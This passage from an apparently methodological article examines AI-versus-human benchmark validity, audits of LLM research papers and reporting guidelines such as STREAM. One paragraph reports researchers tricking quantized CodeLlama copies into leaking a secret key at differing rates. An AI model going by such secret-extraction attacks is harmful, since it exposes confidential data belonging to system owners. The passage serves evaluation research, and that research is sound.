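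Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks. With so few, a single task on which one model succeeds completely and the other fails completely adds nine points to the difference between their averages. If the November round was of similar size, a couple of tasks could account for the whole 17-point gap. The gap is good evidence that the two models differ at Epoch's work, but much weaker evidence about office work elsewhere. Part of the standard is also specific to Epoch, where employees have to design charts in the house style. Another employer might accept a more crowded chart.

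Hong and colleagues had also removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. This makes sense for a test of what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average score. If a model scores 65% on 11 tasks and 100% on a twelfth, dropping the twelfth reduces its average from 68% to 65%. If researchers keep removing solved tasks, the benchmark will continue to show models falling short of people, no matter how many of the original tasks models can now do.

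The ranking of the two models can also depend on whose work a study samples. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology, although they thought it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to be most valuable and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate.

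### People, tasks, models, time and settings

A finding may generalise well in one respect and badly in another. GPT-4's multiple-choice score barely changed when a critic repeated the test, but its percentile depended heavily on the comparison group. People often use evidence that a finding generalises in one respect to claim that it generalises in another.

| Claim about other ... | Evidence that bears on it | Evidence that doesn't |
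|---|---|---|
| People | Scores from several clearly described groups, as in the bar exam re-analysis | More runs of the model |
| Tasks | Results from separately chosen sets of work, such as Epoch's tasks and GDPx | More questions from the same exam |
| Models | Separate results for each model on the same task | One average over old and new models |
| Times | The same test repeated later under the same model name | Many runs on one day |
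| Settings | Tests in the place and manner in which people would use the model | A higher score on self-contained problems |

Changes of model are the easiest to study properly, because researchers can hold everything else constant. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which the evaluation organisation METR gave participants eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster, and randomly assigned each of them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. Because the assignment was random, most of the difference is probably due to the model. A study that found "people with AI" to be a certain amount faster would therefore need to name the model, because the figure would soon be out of date.

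The pilot used one task, so it can't show that Fable 5 would save as much time on another. It also studied people working with a model, and the models might rank differently if they worked alone.

Generalisation across settings is harder to study. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) examines three benchmarks of professional work, including the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole job. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, notice conflicting instructions, or decide that a task is not worth doing, and somebody has already done most of that work before a benchmark project reaches a model.

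The same limit applies to the bar exam. Its questions cover general principles rather than the law of any one state, and practising lawyers rarely answer multiple-choice questions. Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed makes the human group more like lawyers, but does not make the task more like legal practice. In the hypothetical study of rental contracts, recruiting 100 more tenancy lawyers would give a better estimate of how lawyers mark those clauses. It would not show how the model handles a tenant who has lost half of the contract and misremembers the rest.

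## Audits of published studies and rules for reporting

Readers can account for a threat to validity only if researchers report enough detail to reveal it. Several teams have counted how often published papers omit these details, and others have written rules about what to report.

### Seventy-two papers on computer security

In *Chasing Shadows*, a paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), Evertz, Risse and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine faults. They started with over 1,000 candidates from eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 and kept those whose main contribution depended on a language model. Two reviewers from a team of 15 coded each paper separately, then discussed their differences. Agreement averaged 0.55 on Fleiss' kappa, which is only moderate, so the fault rates are approximate.

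Few of these papers were meant to compare models with people, but four of the faults would be as serious in a study that did. The counts include papers where the fault was only likely or affected only part of the work.

| Fault | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 62 (86%) | 0 |
| Test items may have been in the training data | 47 (65%) | 10 |
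| Findings extended to models that nobody tested | 34 (47%) | 5 |
| Prompt poorly suited to the task, or the same for every model and experiment | 23 (32%) | 5 |

Every paper had at least one of the nine faults, and authors discussed 15.7% of the faults that the reviewers found. The zero in the first row, for missing model versions, makes this figure look worse than it is. An author who notices that the version is missing will usually just add it, which leaves no fault to discuss. Without that row, authors discussed about a fifth of the faults.

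For 27 of the 47 papers in the second row, the reviewers inferred from dates and public availability that the model had probably seen the test items. Evertz and colleagues then checked one widely used set of software flaws. They gave seven models the first half of each of 100 programmers' notes and 100 pieces of code, and no model completed any of them correctly. This suggests that the second row's 65% may be too high, though it doesn't prove that the items were absent from training. The fourth row counts the use of one fixed prompt for all models as a fault, although some researchers consider identical instructions the fair choice.

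Running a model only once is a separate problem from the nine faults. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey by Cao and colleagues of 572 code benchmarks released between 2014 and 2025, 64% of which reported a single run without controlling for randomness.

### What a missing version number can hide

Evertz and colleagues repeated an experiment on detecting hateful tweets. The original paper named the model as GPT-4, and they tried three versions that OpenAI offered at the time.

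| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |

If human moderators caught 60% of the hateful tweets, the first version would catch many more than they did and the second many fewer. The third is a weaker example because GPT-4.1 is a separate product that few authors would call GPT-4.

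Open-weight models have a similar problem, because suppliers compress them to run on smaller machines. Evertz and colleagues gave CodeLlama 7B a secret key and tried to trick it into revealing the key. Copies from two suppliers, both compressed to 4 bits per parameter, revealed it in 15.5% and 58.2% of attacks. A paper that gave the model's name and compression level would therefore not identify which copy the researchers used.

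Estimates of how many papers report the model version differ widely. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found the exact version in only 16.4% of the papers it analysed. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found a specific version for 65 of 69 research tasks, or 94%. The two reviews most likely used different definitions of a version. A lenient coder might accept "GPT-4" where a strict one would require "gpt-4-0613".

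### Fifty-two papers of advice

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers that recommend how to evaluate AI systems. From 748 candidates, the reviewers kept 52 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and extracted 730 recommendations, which cover every stage from design to publication. Two reviewers coded the recommendations separately and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was at least 0.87 on every dimension that allowed only one label per recommendation). The review shows what experts advise, so it can't be used to estimate how common any fault is.

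Reuel and colleagues audited about 102,000 public test results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the outside evaluators had filled in 16.6% of these fields and the developers none. Some blanks may have arisen when contributors copied results into the database, so the original reports may be somewhat more complete. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores diverged by more than the audit's 5% threshold in about half the cases, and readers can't tell why without the settings.

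### The software engineering guidelines

*Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024) proposed a first set of rules for software engineering research. A group of 22 researchers expanded them into the guidelines that Baltes and colleagues submitted to a journal in August 2025 and revised in February and May 2026. Researchers who follow the guidelines have to meet every requirement marked "must". They may depart from a recommendation marked "should" if they briefly justify the departure and discuss its likely effect.

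| Subject | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Give the exact model or tool version, the settings and the date of the experiment | Give default settings and any checksum, and explain the choice of model |
| Prompts | Publish all prompts unless they are confidential, and say which model got which | Explain how the prompts developed and how the researchers chose between variants |
| Repeated runs | Use suitable statistical tests when comparing models or tools | Repeat the experiment, report the spread of results and justify the number of runs |
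| Human validation, where used | Define what the judges are assessing and share any new rating scales | Use several judges for subjective questions, report their agreement and allow for differences in experience |

The guidelines recommend repeated runs but don't require them, so a study with one run per task can comply if its authors explain why. The guidelines set no minimum number of runs, but suggest using a power analysis or adding runs until the averages stabilize.

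Baltes and colleagues describe a human validation procedure for judging a model's output. Two or three experts rate a first batch of items together and write down their decision rules. They then rate further batches separately, discussing disagreements and revising the rules after each one, until Krippendorff's alpha passes a target such as 0.8. Once agreement has held for two or three batches, one expert can finish the work alone. For studies in which people do the same task as the model, their guidelines mostly refer researchers to Schneider and colleagues' plan.

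### What STREAM requires about a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is more specific about human participants. It covers AI developers' reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A grader gives each of 28 criteria a full point, half a point or nothing, and five of the criteria concern the baseline.

| Subject | Needed for half a point | Also needed for a full point |
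|---|---|---|
| Participants | Their number, field, and education or experience | How the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Scores | A suitable summary, such as the average | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any differences between the human test and the model's |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the researchers motivated people, and the time people actually spent |
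| No baseline: the reason | Why a human comparison was not feasible or not informative | Supporting detail, such as a rough cost |
| No baseline: the substitute | Another way to interpret the score | Why the substitute is valid, and its main uncertainties |

The developer's own report has to include the details, even if another paper already contains them. A developer with no human baseline might say that export laws made recruitment impractical, or that older models already score far above experts. It could instead compare the model's score with one that a panel of experts had agreed would be worrying or, for a less advanced model, with the score of a more advanced one. *STREAM* warns that comparing models only with other models can hide a dangerous absolute level of capability, because the standard rises with each release.

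The standard grades only the reporting, and it states that a report on a badly flawed evaluation can comply. A developer could recruit two students, pay them nothing, give them ten minutes without the internet, and report all of this and a very wide confidence interval. The report could earn full marks on the first three rows. Readers could see that the baseline is unreliable, but they still wouldn't learn how well experts do.

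### An admission of a single run

*Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* compares a structured system called Timeless with a two-sentence prompt. Both use gpt-4o-mini to write acceptance criteria, which are short scenarios describing what a piece of software should do. Under "threats to validity", the paper states that "All results are from a single run per document", gives the model and the month, and adds that new runs may produce different scenarios. Although this study compares two uses of a model, a comparison with people could report the same limitation.

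This shows that nobody measured the variation between runs, so small differences deserve little trust. In the same paper, for example, Timeless covered an average of 94.3% of the requirements in each of four documents, compared with 92.9% for the simple prompt.

| Document | Requirements | Covered by Timeless | Covered by the simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password manager | 32 | 27 | 29 |
| Web shop | 30 | 29 | 30 |
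| Crime records | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| Internet services | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Total | 107 | 100 | 100 |

The published percentages imply that each method covered exactly 100 requirements. Timeless has the higher average only because the one document on which it did better was the shortest. If a second run of the simple prompt had covered two more requirements in that document, the simple prompt would have led, 95.4% to 94.3%. The paper sensibly calls the coverage comparable, but readers still can't work out how likely such a change is.

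The expert ratings have the same weakness in a less obvious form. Four researchers rated the scenarios without knowing which system had produced them, and Timeless scored higher for correctness in 15 of the 16 rater-document pairs. These comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because all four raters saw the same output. The largest gap in correctness was on the document about internet services, where the simple prompt had produced only seven scenarios. If that was an unlucky run, it affected all four raters' scores.

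The study could easily have measured coverage over more runs. Timeless took about 59 seconds per document and the simple prompt about 22, so ten runs of everything would take less than an hour, and a program measured the coverage. Repeating the expert ratings would have taken much more work, because the experts rated 190 scenarios for correctness and again for executability. Rating a second run of only one or two documents would have been a reasonable compromise.

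Baltes and colleagues object to lists of threats that mention nondeterminism or contamination without showing how these apply to the particular study. They advise reviewers to treat a formulaic limitations section as grounds for a major revision. The Gherkin paper's sentence is better because it describes what the authors did, but it doesn't identify which findings could change.

### What a reader can repair

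Readers can correct some faults in a published study without new data. OpenAI published GPT-4's bar exam score as well as its percentile, so a critic could compare the score with those of other groups of candidates. If researchers publish every answer from the model and the participants, others can score them against a corrected key, drop a disputed item or recalculate an interval that was computed as if ten runs were ten participants. Baltes and colleagues recommend publishing the full logs of prompts and replies where privacy allows, which probably lets readers correct more faults than any of their other disclosure rules.

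Other faults can't be corrected without data that nobody collected. Microsoft disclosed that the physicians in its diagnosis study could not use reference works, but nobody could tell how much this mattered until other physicians took the test with references. New data would also be needed if a study used only two experts, only one wording of the prompt, or test items that the model may have memorised. Disclosing these faults should make readers less confident in the results, but it doesn't show what the results would have been without them.

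If a study ran a model only once, another team can add runs if it has the exact prompts and model version and the developer still offers that version. OpenAI supplies a "fingerprint" that shows when the system behind a model has changed, but researchers can't use it to return to the earlier system. Baltes and colleagues therefore recommend testing an open-weight model alongside a commercial one, and require this for benchmarks. That keeps part of the study repeatable, though researchers can learn little from new runs of the open-weight model about how much the commercial one varied.

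### Whether the rules work, and what they cost

There is little direct evidence that reporting rules change what researchers do. The NDSS audit can't show whether the software engineering guidelines had an effect, because its papers date from 2023 and 2024 and the first version of the guidelines appeared only in November 2024. The 94% in *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* can't show an improvement without an earlier figure from the same coders. ESEIW (2026), a software engineering conference week in Munich, advertised a half-day tutorial on the guidelines for October, which is a sign of promotion and perhaps of interest.

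The limited evidence suggests that agreeing with a reporting rule does not ensure that researchers follow it. In *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, more than 80% of survey respondents called the exact model version essential, about five times the share of papers that gave it. Reuel and colleagues note that researchers have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, which they attribute to the work of filling them in. Their own system collects most of its fields automatically. Enforcement by reviewers might also help, since the incomplete papers in these audits had passed peer review. A fair test would compare reporting before and after enforcement begins, both in journals that enforce the rules and in similar journals that don't.

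Researchers have no good excuse for neglecting the easiest rules, such as stating the version, settings and date, which takes a sentence or two. *STREAM* was designed so that developers could meet many of its criteria in a few sentences. Repeated runs cost money and use energy, and an open-weight model may need expensive hardware. Paying people is usually the largest expense. In one of *STREAM*'s invented examples, 15 experts work for up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, for a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. Halving the margin of error on their average score would take about 60 experts and up to $96,000.
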